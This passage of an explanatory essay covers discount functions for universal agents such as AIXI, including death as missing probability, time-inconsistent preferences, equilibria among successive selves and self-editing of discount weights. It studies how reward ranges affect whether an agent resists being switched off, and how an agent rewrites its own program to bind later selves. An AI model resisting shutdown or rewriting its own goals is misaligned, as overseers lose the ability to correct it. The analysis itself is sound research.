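| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | moves between about 1/3 and 2/3 | moves between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | moves between 1/3 and 2/3 | approaches 1/2 |

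The results can fail if the weights sometimes increase. In the alternating example, an agent that gives weight only to even cycles always has V_k = 0, while the average approaches 1/2. Hutter gives a smoother example in which the weights rise and fall in ever longer waves. With runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, both limits exist, but V_k approaches 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, while the average approaches 1/2. The universal discount also rises and falls, so the theorems do not apply to it.

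The theorems compare two measures of the same sequence of rewards. They don't show that maximising one leads to the same actions as maximising the other. For example, in the environment with a single reward of (k − 1)/k, both limits are 0 for every policy, but only the discounting agent has a reason to collect the reward.

### Objections to a growing horizon

Power discounting still has a free parameter, β. The horizon is about 0.4 times the agent's age for β = 3, equal to its age for β = 2, 3 times its age for β = 1.5 and 1,023 times its age for β = 1.1. Hutter accepted that a very large or very small ratio of horizon to age would need justifying, just as a choice of m or γ does. He was content with any ratio of ordinary size, but his arguments don't show why 1 is better than 3. Still, a poor choice of β matters less than a poor choice of γ. If a task requires plans of 1,000 cycles, an agent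 with β = 3 has a long enough horizon after about 2,400 cycles, while an agent with γ = 0.99 never does.

A more serious problem is that the agent starts out very short-sighted. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the first reward has as much weight as all later rewards together. Suppose that in cycle 1 the agent can take a reward of 1 and receive nothing afterwards, or receive nothing in cycle 1 and 0.9 in every later cycle. Taking the 1 is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.45, so it takes the 1. If the same choice came in cycle 2, taking the 1 would be worth 0.33 and waiting 0.6, so it would wait. This longer horizon comes too late to help if the agent has already made an irreversible mistake.

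Restarting the agent and counting from cycle 1 again shortens its horizon, even if it keeps all its memories. An agent that has run for a million cycles has a horizon of a million cycles, which drops to one after the restart. In simulations of an agent with power discounting, Lamont and colleagues saw the growing horizon affect when the agent chose to collect distant rewards, so resetting the count could change its behaviour.

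The designer could avoid this by continuing the old count after a restart. For a new agent, the designer could start the count at a later number s, using weights 1/((k+s)(k+s+1)), so that the horizon is k + s from the start. But s is another arbitrary number of cycles, the kind of parameter power discounting was supposed to remove.

The horizon also depends on how the designer divides time into cycles. Leike concedes that discrete steps may seem unnatural in a continuous world, but points out that a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies. This justifies using steps, but not any particular step length.

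Power discounting handles this problem well if all cycles have the same length. After running for an hour, an agent with weights 1/(k(k+1)) has a horizon of one hour, whether a cycle lasts a second or a minute. A geometric agent with γ = 0.99 looks 69 seconds ahead in the first case and 69 minutes in the second. The near-harmonic horizon of about k² also depends on cycle length. After an hour, it is about 150 days with one-second cycles and two and a half days with one-minute cycles.

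Power discounting also has a problem, however, if the length of a cycle changes during the agent's life. Suppose an agent runs for a year at one cycle per second and its owner then moves it to hardware that runs 1,000 cycles per second. Its horizon is still about 31.5 million cycles, and its weights and plans, counted in cycles, have not changed, but it now looks less than nine hours ahead instead of a year.

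## Can discounting come from the environment instead of the agent?

All the options so far give the agent its own list of weights. Alternatively, the agent can simply add up its rewards while the environment makes early rewards count for more, either by giving smaller rewards later or by creating a risk that the agent dies before later rewards arrive. A risk of death can explain geometric, hyperbolic and power weights, but it cannot replace a discount function in AIXI, because AIXI considers its death less and less likely the longer it survives.

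### Environments with a bounded total reward

Legg and Hutter proposed dropping the discount function in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and developed the idea in a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to measure a machine's intelligence by its success in all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight.

Legg and Hutter found that any such measure has to compare early and late success. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up in cycle 640 and leads after that. With geometric discounting, the second agent ranks higher only if γ is above about 0.9983. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different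 one for each γ. They considered the weights 1/k², but thought there was a simpler solution.

Discounting does two things in their analysis. It keeps the total reward finite, and it determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Both are unnecessary if the measure includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then just its expected total reward,

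V = E[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …] ≤ 1.

The environment with the two agents has infinite total reward, so it doesn't qualify, but many versions of it do. One version divides every reward by 100 and gives no reward after cycle 100, so the first agent gets a total of 0.9 and the explorer gets 0.36. Another divides by 1,000 and stops after cycle 1,000, so the first agent still gets 0.9 but the explorer gets 0.936. The measure includes both versions, along with every other computable way of spreading the rewards over time, and weights them by simplicity.

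Moving discounting into the environment removes the discount parameter and allows preferences that no discount function can express. For example, an environment can give a larger reward for a meal when the agent has not eaten recently, whereas a discount function weights all rewards in the same cycle equally. Because the agent then gives every cycle the same weight, it also has no reason to break its plans.

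### Objections to the bound

A game can easily have a limited total reward, but it seems odd to require this of the universe. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent's reward is an interpretation of what happens in the universe, not part of the universe itself. A more accurate model would therefore have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. The limit would then apply to the goal system, not to the laws of physics.

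This answers the objection, but somebody still has to design the goal system. *Universal Intelligence* suggests geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to limit total reward, so the designer must again choose γ. This choice has little effect on a measure that averages over all goal systems, but it matters a great deal to someone building one agent with one goal.

Lattimore and Hutter similarly call the approach elegant, but note that a discount function lets whoever controls the agent explicitly adjust how short-sighted it is. Without one, a designer who wants faster results has to change the rewards.

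The bound is also hard to check. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the definition into a practical test, points out that we cannot know whether a program will stay within it. We could stop giving rewards once the total reached 1, but an environment that gives 0.9 per cycle would then reach the limit in its second cycle. Geometric discounting would let the tester end a trial when little weight remained, but it would give the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most. The test therefore uses undiscounted trials of fixed length, which is equivalent to giving the agent a fixed lifetime.

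If rewards can be negative, bounding them does not guarantee that every policy has a value. In an environment where rewards alternate between −1 and 1, the running total never converges. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which also leaves discounting to the environments, allows only environments in which every agent has a value between −1 and 1.

A more basic problem is that a bound on total reward does not guarantee that a best policy exists. The stopping environment satisfies the bound because its single reward is always below 1. Every policy there has a value, which is enough to define a measure of intelligence, but an agent that tries to maximise its total reward can still wait forever.

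### A constant chance of ending

Suppose that after each cycle the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of ending, whatever it does. It receives the reward of cycle t only if it survives the t − 1 cycles before it, which has probability γ^(t−1). Its expected total reward is therefore

r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …,

where r_t is now the reward it would receive if it survived. These are geometric weights. An agent that faces a 1% risk per cycle and doesn't discount makes the same choices as an immortal agent with γ = 0.99.

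This gives γ a meaning we could check against evidence, such as how often similar machines break down. It also explains why geometric weights look the same at every age. If the risk is constant and known, an agent that has survived 1,000 cycles has the same chance of surviving the next 50 as a new agent.

The two agents differ, however, if actions can change the risk, so a discount function can replace a risk only if the agent cannot influence it. Suppose the mortal agent earns 1 per cycle and can give up its first reward to make a repair that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.1% from the second cycle on. The repair raises its expected total reward from 100 to 990. An immortal agent with γ = 0.99 would only lose the first reward by making the repair.

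### An unknown chance of ending

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Sozou used uncertainty about the risk of losing a reward to explain hyperbolic discounting. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* illustrates his argument with an animal that stores food, which others may steal. The hazard rate λ is the risk of loss per unit of time. If λ is constant and known, the reward survives until time t with probability e^(−λt), which again gives geometric weights.

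If λ is unknown, the animal has to average over its possible values. Suppose it gives them an exponential prior with mean κ, which has density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ). The probability that the reward survives until time t is then

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) dλ = 1/(1 + κt), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

This is the hyperbolic curve. With κ = 0.2 per day, a reward has a 14.3% chance of surviving for 30 days. With a known hazard of 0.2 per day, the chance would be 0.25%. The first figure is higher because the hazard may be much lower than 0.2, and low hazards account for most of the cases in which a reward lasts a month.

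For the same reason, survival is evidence of a low hazard. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, calculate how the estimate changes. For an exponential prior, the expected hazard at time k is κ/(1 + κk), which falls from 20% a day at the start to 2.9% a day after 30 days. The probability of surviving until t, given survival until k, is

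S(t)/S(k) = (1 + κk)/(1 + κt).

These are the original weights 1/(1 + κt) multiplied by 1 + κk, so someone who uses them keeps to their plans, as they would with Strulik's hyperbolic weights.

The inconsistent weights 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) come from restarting the curve at every decision, as if the reward had not already survived for k days. With κ = 0.2, both people in the table planned on day 0 to wait for $110 on day 31 rather than take $100 on day 30.

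| Person on day 30 | Estimated hazard per day | Weight of day 31 | Value of the $110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned from 30 days of survival | 0.029 | 7/7.2 = 0.972 | $106.9 | wait |
| Starts the curve again | 0.2 | 1/1.2 = 0.833 | $91.7 | take $100 |

Starting again would make sense if a stranger made a new offer on day 30, because the old offer's survival would be weak evidence about the new one, but not if the person has been observing the same risk for a month.

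Sozou's account doesn't show that people discount this way. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that the account leaves out any dislike of waiting itself. *The anatomy of choice* adds that we cannot work out which beliefs produced someone's choices by fitting a discount parameter to them.

### Uncertain end times in reinforcement learning

Schultheis and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that make a series of decisions. They use a more general prior, the gamma distribution, which gives survival probabilities of

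S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β_0)^(α_0).

These are hyperbolic weights with κ = 1/β_0 and exponent β = α_0. At time t, the agent weights a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t), the probability that it survives to τ given that it has survived to t. The value of a situation depends on when the agent reaches it, because an older agent faces a lower estimated hazard and is more willing to wait. As the agent ages, its preference between an immediate reward and a larger one a day later can change, but its preference between rewards on two fixed dates does not.

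They prove that the value is finite for bounded rewards if α_0 is greater than 1, and infinite if α_0 is 1 or less and the rewards have a lower bound. The lower bound has to be positive, since an agent that never receives a reward has a value of 0. Sozou's exponential prior is the boundary case α_0 = 1, where the value is still infinite for such rewards, because the prior puts so much probability on tiny hazards that the expected lifetime is infinite.

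A similar calculation in discrete cycles leads to power discounting. Let q be the unknown probability of ending after each cycle, and give it a prior with density 2q, so that high risks are more likely than low ones. The reward of cycle k then has the weight

∫ (1 − q)^(k−1) · 2q dq = 2/(k(k+1)), with q running from 0 to 1.

Apart from the factor 2, these are the weights 1/(k(k+1)), whose effective horizon equals the agent's age. An agent could therefore look further ahead as it ages simply because its survival is evidence that the risk is low. It starts out short-sighted because in cycle 1 it gives a probability of 2/3 to ending after that cycle. By cycle 98, this probability has fallen to 2%.

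On this reading, whether an agent should keep its old cycle count depends on the danger it faces. If the danger is the same after a restart, past survival is still evidence and the count should continue. If an agent moves to hardware that runs 1,000 times faster and the danger comes from outside events, the agent should measure its age in hours, not cycles. After a year of survival, it would still look a year ahead, which is now about 31.5 billion cycles.

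### How AIXI represents its own end

AIXI doesn't need a separate hazard rate, because its mixture already includes programs that print observations and rewards for a while and then halt or compute forever without printing anything more. We cannot remove all of these programs, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will keep printing. The probabilities of all possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1.

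Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's probability of dying. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, it is

L_ν(h a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h a),

where e runs over all possible pairs of observation and reward. If programs with 3/4 of the weight print another percept after action a and the rest print nothing, the probability of death is 1/4. The agent is a rule that chooses an action after each percept, so without another percept it can do nothing more.

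They prove that for an agent that maximises value, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state where every reward is 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it would be the best possible outcome if the designer subtracted 1 from those rewards. The range of rewards thus matters for whether an agent would resist being switched off.

Missing probability, interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, can act as a discount. If the true environment loses 1% of the probability in every cycle, AIμ makes the same choices as an agent with γ = 0.99 in a version of the environment without death. AIμ knows the risk, so it keeps discounting this way for as long as it lives.

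### Why AIXI stops expecting to die

AIXI has to learn the risk from experience, but it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues compare the true environment μ with a safe version of it, which shares out the probability missing from μ among the possible percepts in proportion to their probabilities. Whenever AIXI survives a risky cycle, the safe version has given the percept a higher probability than μ did. AIXI therefore shifts its belief towards the safe version, and no percept can shift it back.

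Suppose an agent considers only these two environments, gives each a prior weight of 1/2, and faces an actual risk of 1% per cycle.

| Cycles survived | Real chance of surviving that long | Agent's estimate of the risk in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 0.0065% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 0.00004% |

Martin and colleagues prove that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. With a constant risk, the agent will eventually die, so the limit describes what it would believe if it kept surviving. Seeing other machines fail would not prevent this, because AIXI's mixture also includes environments in which other machines fail but AIXI never does.

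The inference is correct given the agent's prior. If half of all agents lived in the safe environment, almost all the survivors after 1,000 cycles would be there. But an agent that does face the 1% risk becomes far too confident that it is safe.

This undermines any attempt to use the risk of death as AIXI's discount function. In the example, the agent's initial probability of surviving t cycles is 1/2 + 1/2 · 0.99^t, which never falls below 1/2. If these probabilities were its only discount weights, their sum would be infinite. Sozou's prior also gives an infinite sum, but its discount weights approach zero because it gives no positive probability to a hazard of exactly zero. AIXI gives positive prior weight to environments with no risk of death, so its discount weights level off above zero.

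Suppose the agent in the table survives 1,000 cycles and then enters the stopping environment, counting cycles from 1 again. AIμ, which knows the risk is 1% per cycle, would stop in cycle 9 or 10, which are equally good. The agent in the table estimates its total risk of ever dying at about 0.004%, and in every cycle the gain from waiting is larger than the risk it estimates. It has no best time to stop, so it can keep waiting until it dies without a reward.

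AIXI may nevertheless continue to believe that an action it has never tried would kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never learns whether it would survive the fall. A discount function can't express this belief, because it gives a reward in cycle 100 the same weight whether or not the agent jumped in cycle 1.

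## What should an agent do if it knows that its discounting will change?

An agent whose discount weights will change can ignore the change, bind its later selves to its present plan, or plan around what they will do. Planning around them prevents the worst failures, but it often leaves several policies to choose from, and some of these are worse for every self than another policy.

### Naive, committed and foresighted agents

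A "self" here is the agent in one cycle, with that cycle's weights. A naive agent finds the best plan under its current weights and wrongly assumes that its later selves will follow it. The receding-horizon agents that never stop in the stopping environment are naive. A committed agent makes the same plan but can force its later selves to carry it out. A foresighted agent, which economists call sophisticated, predicts what its later selves will do and chooses its current action accordingly.

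Strotz described all three in 1955. He called a person who doesn't notice the problem a spendthrift. His examples of commitment include savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to receive a nine-month salary over twelve months. He thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities keeps people from committing themselves more often, and also makes them willing to pay to keep their options open. Uncertainty is a weaker reason for a universal agent not to commit, because the agent could bind itself to a policy that already includes a response to every observation.

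Lattimore and Hutter compare the options in a small example. In cycle 1 the agent can stop for a reward of 4 and nothing afterwards, or go on for a reward of 1. If it goes on, it can take 3 in cycle 2 and nothing afterwards, or 1 in cycle 2 and 3 in cycle 3. Dividing every reward by 4 would bring them into the usual range without changing any choice. In cycle 1 the agent weights rewards in cycles 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. In cycle 2 it weights rewards in cycles 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

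| Rewards in cycles 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent goes on because it expects 9, but in cycle 2 it prefers the immediate 3 and ends up with only 5 by the weights of cycle 1. The foresighted agent knows that going on would bring 5, so it stops and gets 8. The committed agent gets the full 9. A foresighted agent would therefore give up almost half a unit of its first reward to bind its second self, for example by rewriting its own program. But the second self does best if the first is naive.

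Strotz believed that a foresighted person would act like a geometric discounter whose rate matches the person's true discount curve at zero delay. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.2, that rate is 20% a day at every delay. But his derivation treats consumption in each short interval as fixed, so it leaves out the decision about how much to leave to later selves. Pollak (1968), in *Consistent Planning*, showed that foresight makes no difference to saving if utility is the logarithm of consumption. Each later self then uses a fixed share of the stock it inherits, so 1% more stock adds the same utility at every later date, whatever the shares are. With κ = 0.2 and 30 days to go, the naive and the foresighted person both consume about 10% of their stock per day, half the rate under Strotz's rule.

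### An equilibrium among successive selves

The foresighted agent solved the example by working backwards from the last choice, but an agent without a last cycle has no last choice to work backwards from. Economists such as Peleg and Yaari (1973), in *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes are Changing*, treated the problem as a game between a person's successive selves. Lattimore and Hutter extend this approach to general environments and weights.

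Their game has one player per cycle. Player t chooses only the action of cycle t, for each history that might come before it, and values the outcome by the weights d^t. A policy π is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, for every cycle t and every history h before it,

V_t^π(h) ≥ V_t^π′(h) for every policy π′ that differs from π only in cycle t,

where V_t is the expected value of Σ_(i ≥ t) d_i^t r_i. No player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. The condition also applies after histories that π would never produce, so no player can count on a later one to act against its own preferences. If the weights are time-consistent, all the players rank policies in the same way, and an equilibrium is as good as the best policy.

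Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the weights used in each cycle have a finite sum. (More generally, it exists under the same condition that guarantees a best policy.) The proof has three steps:

1. Change the environment so that all rewards after cycle n are zero. The game now has a last player who matters, and working backwards from that player gives an equilibrium π_n.
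2. Do this for every n. Because the set of policies is compact, some of the policies π_n converge to a policy π, which means that they agree with π for longer and longer.
3. Suppose some player could gain by departing from π. For large n, π_n is close to π and the missing rewards have almost no weight, so the same player could gain by departing from π_n in the shortened environment. This contradicts step 1.

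The stopping environment with equal weights shows why the condition is needed. The equilibria π_n again converge to never stopping, but this is not an equilibrium, because any player gains by stopping if nobody else ever will. No other deterministic policy is an equilibrium either. If infinitely many players would stop, each of them gains by letting the next one stop instead. If only finitely many would stop, every player after the last of them gains by stopping.

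### Choosing among equilibria

In the stopping environment with H = 2, a player counts the rewards of its own cycle and the next. It waits if the next player would stop, because the reward is then slightly larger, and stops if the next player would wait, because waiting would then bring no reward that it counts. The players must therefore alternate, and Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two equilibria, both better than the naive agent's reward of zero. In one, the players in odd cycles stop, and the agent receives 1/2 in cycle 1. In the other, the players in even cycles stop, and the agent receives 2/3 in cycle 2.

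With a longer window, one player in every H stops, so there are H equilibria. For H = 1000, the agent may stop in any cycle from 1 to 1000, with a reward between 0.5 and 0.999.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that with H = 2 the first player can choose between the two equilibria because it moves first. It would choose to wait for 2/3. But if the second player can also choose, it prefers the other equilibrium, in which the third player stops for 3/4. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the next player stops, so an agent that reconsiders the choice in every cycle waits forever, as the naive agent does. Foresight helps here only if something fixes the choice permanently.

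Lattimore and Hutter also write that the equilibrium is unique if no two policies have the same value for any player. This is true in an environment that ends, but it can fail in an endless one. Suppose each player gives a weight of 1 to its own reward and the next one, 0.1 to the one after that, then 0.01 and so on. No player is indifferent between two stopping dates, yet the same two alternating equilibria remain.

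### Why a better list of weights is not enough

Lattimore and Hutter prove that ordinary expectimax sometimes cannot reproduce a foresighted agent's behaviour, whatever list of weights it uses. They delay the example with rewards 4, 3 and 1 by one cycle and put a fair coin toss before it. Heads leaves the example unchanged, and tails reduces the tempting reward from 3 to 1.

After heads, the foresighted agent stops, as before. After tails, its next self values the immediate reward at 3 and the patient branch at 6, so it will be patient. The agent therefore goes on, because going on is now worth 9 and stopping is worth 8. Reducing the tempting reward has increased the value of going on. An expectimax agent could not respond this way, because it expects to reject the tempting branch anyway if the patient one is better. For any one list of weights, it compares the same reward for stopping with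 the same patient branch after both heads and tails.

The proof doesn't account for ties. With weights of 3, 3 and 2, all three branches after heads are worth 12, so an expectimax agent could match the equilibrium by breaking ties the right way. Lowering the last reward after tails from 3 to 2.9 fixes the example. The foresighted agent still goes on after tails, for a value of 8.8 instead of 8, but no list of weights produces both choices unless all three cycles have zero weight.

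### Computing an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter's proof doesn't provide an algorithm, since it doesn't show how to find the policies that converge. Later work gives algorithms for Markov decision processes, environments where the current state contains everything relevant to the future.

An agent that knows which step is the last can work backwards from it. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, develop a form of policy iteration that does this. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study processes that never end. Each player discounts geometrically, but the factor changes from one player to the next. If the factors approach a limit at which all the best policies are equivalent, all players from some cycle T onward can use the same policy,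 and the algorithm works backwards from there. For each earlier player, it must re-evaluate the later choices with that player's own factor, so the work grows with T².

T can be enormous even if the problem has a short description. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the factor changes only once, from γ to 0. With a constant factor, finding a best policy takes polynomial time. They also show how to compute approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. These exist whenever the factors converge.

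Much of the other work uses quasi-hyperbolic weights, 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where β below 1 gives the present extra weight. In *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024), an investor's best choice depends on the value of future wealth, which depends on how the investor's later selves will invest. The equilibrium is a choice that remains best when all later selves make it too. An optimal solution is hard to define when the selves disagree, so *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) also seeks an equilibrium, in which the action depends only on the current state.

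Such an equilibrium may require random actions if the action can depend only on the state. Suppose an agent with H = 2 receives 0.5 in each cycle it waits. If it stops, it receives 1 in that cycle, 0.4 in the next and nothing afterwards. Stopping now is worth 1.4. Waiting is worth 1.5 if the next self stops and 1 if it doesn't. Each self therefore prefers to do the opposite of the next, so neither always stopping nor always waiting is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium under that restriction is for each self to stop with probability 0.8. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guarantees a deterministic equilibrium because it lets the action depend on the history, including the number of the cycle, so the selves can alternate between waiting and stopping.

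Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that equilibria with random actions exist even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, if neither grows too fast. They first add a small bonus for randomness, which makes each self's choice change smoothly with its expectations, and then shrink the bonus to zero.

Cao and Wang also study policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy, lets every self respond to it, and repeats. With constant geometric discounting, each round improves the policy or leaves it equally good. With changing preferences, this guarantee no longer holds. In the example above, the best response to never stopping is always stopping, and the best response to that is never stopping, so the algorithm alternates between the two. They prove that with the bonus and sufficiently strong discounting, the algorithm converges exponentially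 fast to a unique equilibrium. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which the algorithm can end up cycling between two policies even though the equilibrium is unique. A smaller bonus brings the result closer to an equilibrium of the original problem, but convergence then requires stronger discounting.

According to Cao and Wang, earlier reinforcement learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting mainly compute the policy that is best for the first self. That policy suits an agent that can commit to it, but an agent that replans may abandon it.

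### Is it rational to play an equilibrium?

The best argument for foresight is that others can exploit a naive agent. Suppose the person with hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.2, whose preference between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31 reverses, is due to receive the $100. On day 0 a trader offers to swap it for the later payment for a fee of $0.50, and the person accepts, because the swap is worth about $0.99 to them. On day 30 the trader offers to swap the $110 back for an immediate $100, for a fee of $5. The person accepts again, because they value $110 tomorrow at only $91.70, less than the $95 they would have now. They end up with the original payment, less $5.50 in fees. A foresighted person who expected the second offer would refuse the first.

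Economists call such a series of trades a Dutch book. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* argues that people can make themselves less vulnerable to it by sticking to a plan. Strotz, however, thought it rational to drop an old plan once the discount function has changed, and to anticipate doing so when making the plan.

An equilibrium can still be worse for every self than another policy. Suppose an agent can rest in each cycle for a reward of 0.4, or work for no immediate reward and add 0.6 to the reward of the next cycle. It uses quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so the next reward has weight 0.45. By working, the current self would give up 0.4 and gain only 0.27, so resting in every cycle is an equilibrium. Each self values that policy at 2.2, but would value a policy of working in every cycle at 2.7. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*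 (2026) recounts how Laibson found a similar pattern in people's savings, with foresighted consumers who have quasi-hyperbolic weights saving less than geometric discounters.

In a different equilibrium, each self works as long as every earlier self has worked, and after a single lapse all later selves rest. Resting once would reduce a self's value from 2.7 to 2.2, so nobody rests. But the punishment is hard to believe, because after a lapse the remaining selves would all be better off if they forgave it and went back to work. If the current self expects forgiveness, it can rest today and let the others work, which is worth 2.83 instead of 2.7, and each later self can reason in the same way.

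Which of these equilibria a rational agent should play depends on what its selves can expect of one another, which the definition does not specify. Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria with quasi-hyperbolic weights in a standard model of economic growth. We also cannot choose an equilibrium by asking which policy is best for the agent as a whole, because its selves disagree about that. Strotz compared a person over time to an infinite number of individuals, with the usual difficulties of weighing one individual's welfare against another's.

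Equilibrium play is therefore rational in a limited sense. It gives an agent a plan that no single self has a reason to break, if the agent knows all its future weights and its selves expect the same equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter call it "arguably rational" and leave open how an agent should choose among equilibria. They consider this another reason to give an agent time-consistent weights from the start.

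## Would an agent with inconsistent discounting rewrite itself?

A foresighted agent takes the discount weights of its later selves as given and plans around them. If it can edit its own program, it can instead change those weights so that its later selves prefer to carry out its plan. The agent gains from this, judged by its present weights, whenever a later self would otherwise have departed from the plan.

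### What the edit is worth

Under the agent's present discount weights, the best plan is worth at least as much as any other policy, including the one its later selves would follow without the edit. After the edit, all later selves rank policies as the present self does, so they carry out that plan. The edit is worth the difference in value between that plan and the policy they would otherwise follow.

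In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the first self can stop for a reward of 4 or go on. Binding the second self is worth 9 − 8 = 1. After the edit, the second self weights the rewards of cycles 2 and 3 by 1 and 2 instead of 3 and 1. It values the immediate reward of 3 at 3 and the patient branch at 1 + 2 · 3 = 7, so it chooses the patient branch.

One edit is enough. If the agent edits itself in cycle k, it sets

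d_t^j = d_t^k for every later cycle j and all t ≥ j.

These weights satisfy the consistency theorem from cycle k onward, with a factor of 1. Each later self already has the same weights as the self that made the first edit, so it gains nothing by editing them again.

The change to the program can be small. A comment on the post *Against discount rates* describes a hypothetical agent that gives full weight to benefits within the next year, half weight to those between 1 and 100 years away, and none to later ones. At any moment, this agent would want to replace the current-time variable in its program with a constant equal to the time of the edit.

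### What kind of agent results

We can work out the new agent by taking the weights of one cycle and keeping them for life. The table shows the case where the agent edits itself in cycle 1.

| Discounting before the edit | Weight of cycle t after the edit | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t−1) | the same agent as before |
| Receding horizon H | 1 if t ≤ H, otherwise 0 | fixed lifetime of H cycles |
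| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 for t = 1, then βδ^(t−1) | geometric with factor δ from cycle 2 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − 1))^β | its horizon grows with age |

For an agent with a receding horizon of 1,000 cycles, the edit ends its procrastination in the stopping environment. It stops in cycle 1000 and receives 0.999 instead of nothing. But its fixed lifetime ends there, so from cycle 1001 on it may do anything. An owner who wanted it to keep working would be worse off in any environment that still offered rewards.

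The hyperbolic agent becomes more far-sighted. For β above 1, the weight remaining from cycle t onward is approximately

(1 + κ(t − 1))^(1−β) / (κ(β − 1)).

After h more cycles, t becomes t + h. Half the weight is left when

(1 + κ(t + h − 1)) / (1 + κ(t − 1)) = 2^(1/(β−1)),

which gives an effective horizon of about

h = (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) · (t − 1 + 1/κ).

This formula follows from the weights but is not a published theorem. With κ = 0.2 and β = 2, the horizon is 5 cycles in cycle 1, about 104 in cycle 100 and about 10,004 in cycle 10,000. Without the edit, it would stay at 5. If κ = 1, the edited agent uses exactly the power weights t^(−β). A smaller κ gives it a longer horizon at the start, so it is less short-sighted early on than an agent with power discounting.

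*A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012) had described the result in words. An agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbolic discount curve to one point in time, and its discounting would flatten out over the rest of its life. The post suggests that people may do something similar, though imperfectly, when they stick to old plans to stay consistent.

The horizon also depends on when the agent edits itself. If it does so in cycle k, t − 1 in the horizon formula becomes t − k, so the horizon starts growing only from that cycle. The self that makes the edit permanently favours the cycles just after its own. A later self would have favoured different cycles, so each self has a reason to make the edit before the next one can.

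### Miller and Yampolskiy's argument

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They consider three possible origins for an AGI's utility function. If the function emerges unpredictably from the program, they write, it will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are. If it comes from human brains, the AGI could inherit the inconsistency of human preferences. The third possibility is that programmers choose the function.

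Becoming more rational would not remove the inconsistency either. Economists call an agent rational if it has complete and transitive preferences and chooses what it most prefers. An agent can meet these conditions in every cycle and still disagree with its later selves.

The argument that most ways of discounting are inconsistent is weaker than it looks, because it counts only functions of the delay. Weights that depend on the date are consistent whatever their shape. Counting functions also doesn't show which ones a training process tends to produce. Although exact consistency may be rare, small departures from it cause only small losses. Miller and Yampolskiy themselves mention that access to credit favours consistency, since an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate i values an amount Y that arrives in t periods at Y/(1 + i)^t, and so discounts money geometrically.

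The evidence from language models is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted discount curves to models' choices and found that a hyperbolic curve closely matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential one did not. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models became larger. However, the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. For most of them, the probability of choosing the later sum didn't vary regularly with the delay and the size of the premium. Even a perfect hyperbolic curve wouldn't show whether a model will break its plans, because a power discounter, which keeps to its plans, gives the same answers when it first starts to act.

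Miller and Yampolskiy suppose that an AGI with inconsistent preferences would regard its future selves as, in a sense, other agents. It could not just accept their different priorities, because they would then be its own and there would be no conflict. Miller and Yampolskiy propose an edit that gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t + m) instead of 1/(1 + t), where m is the number of periods since the edit. This is the frozen hyperbolic curve with κ = 1 and β = 1. Its weights sum to infinity, so the horizon formula doesn't apply, and in some environments the agent has no best plan to preserve.

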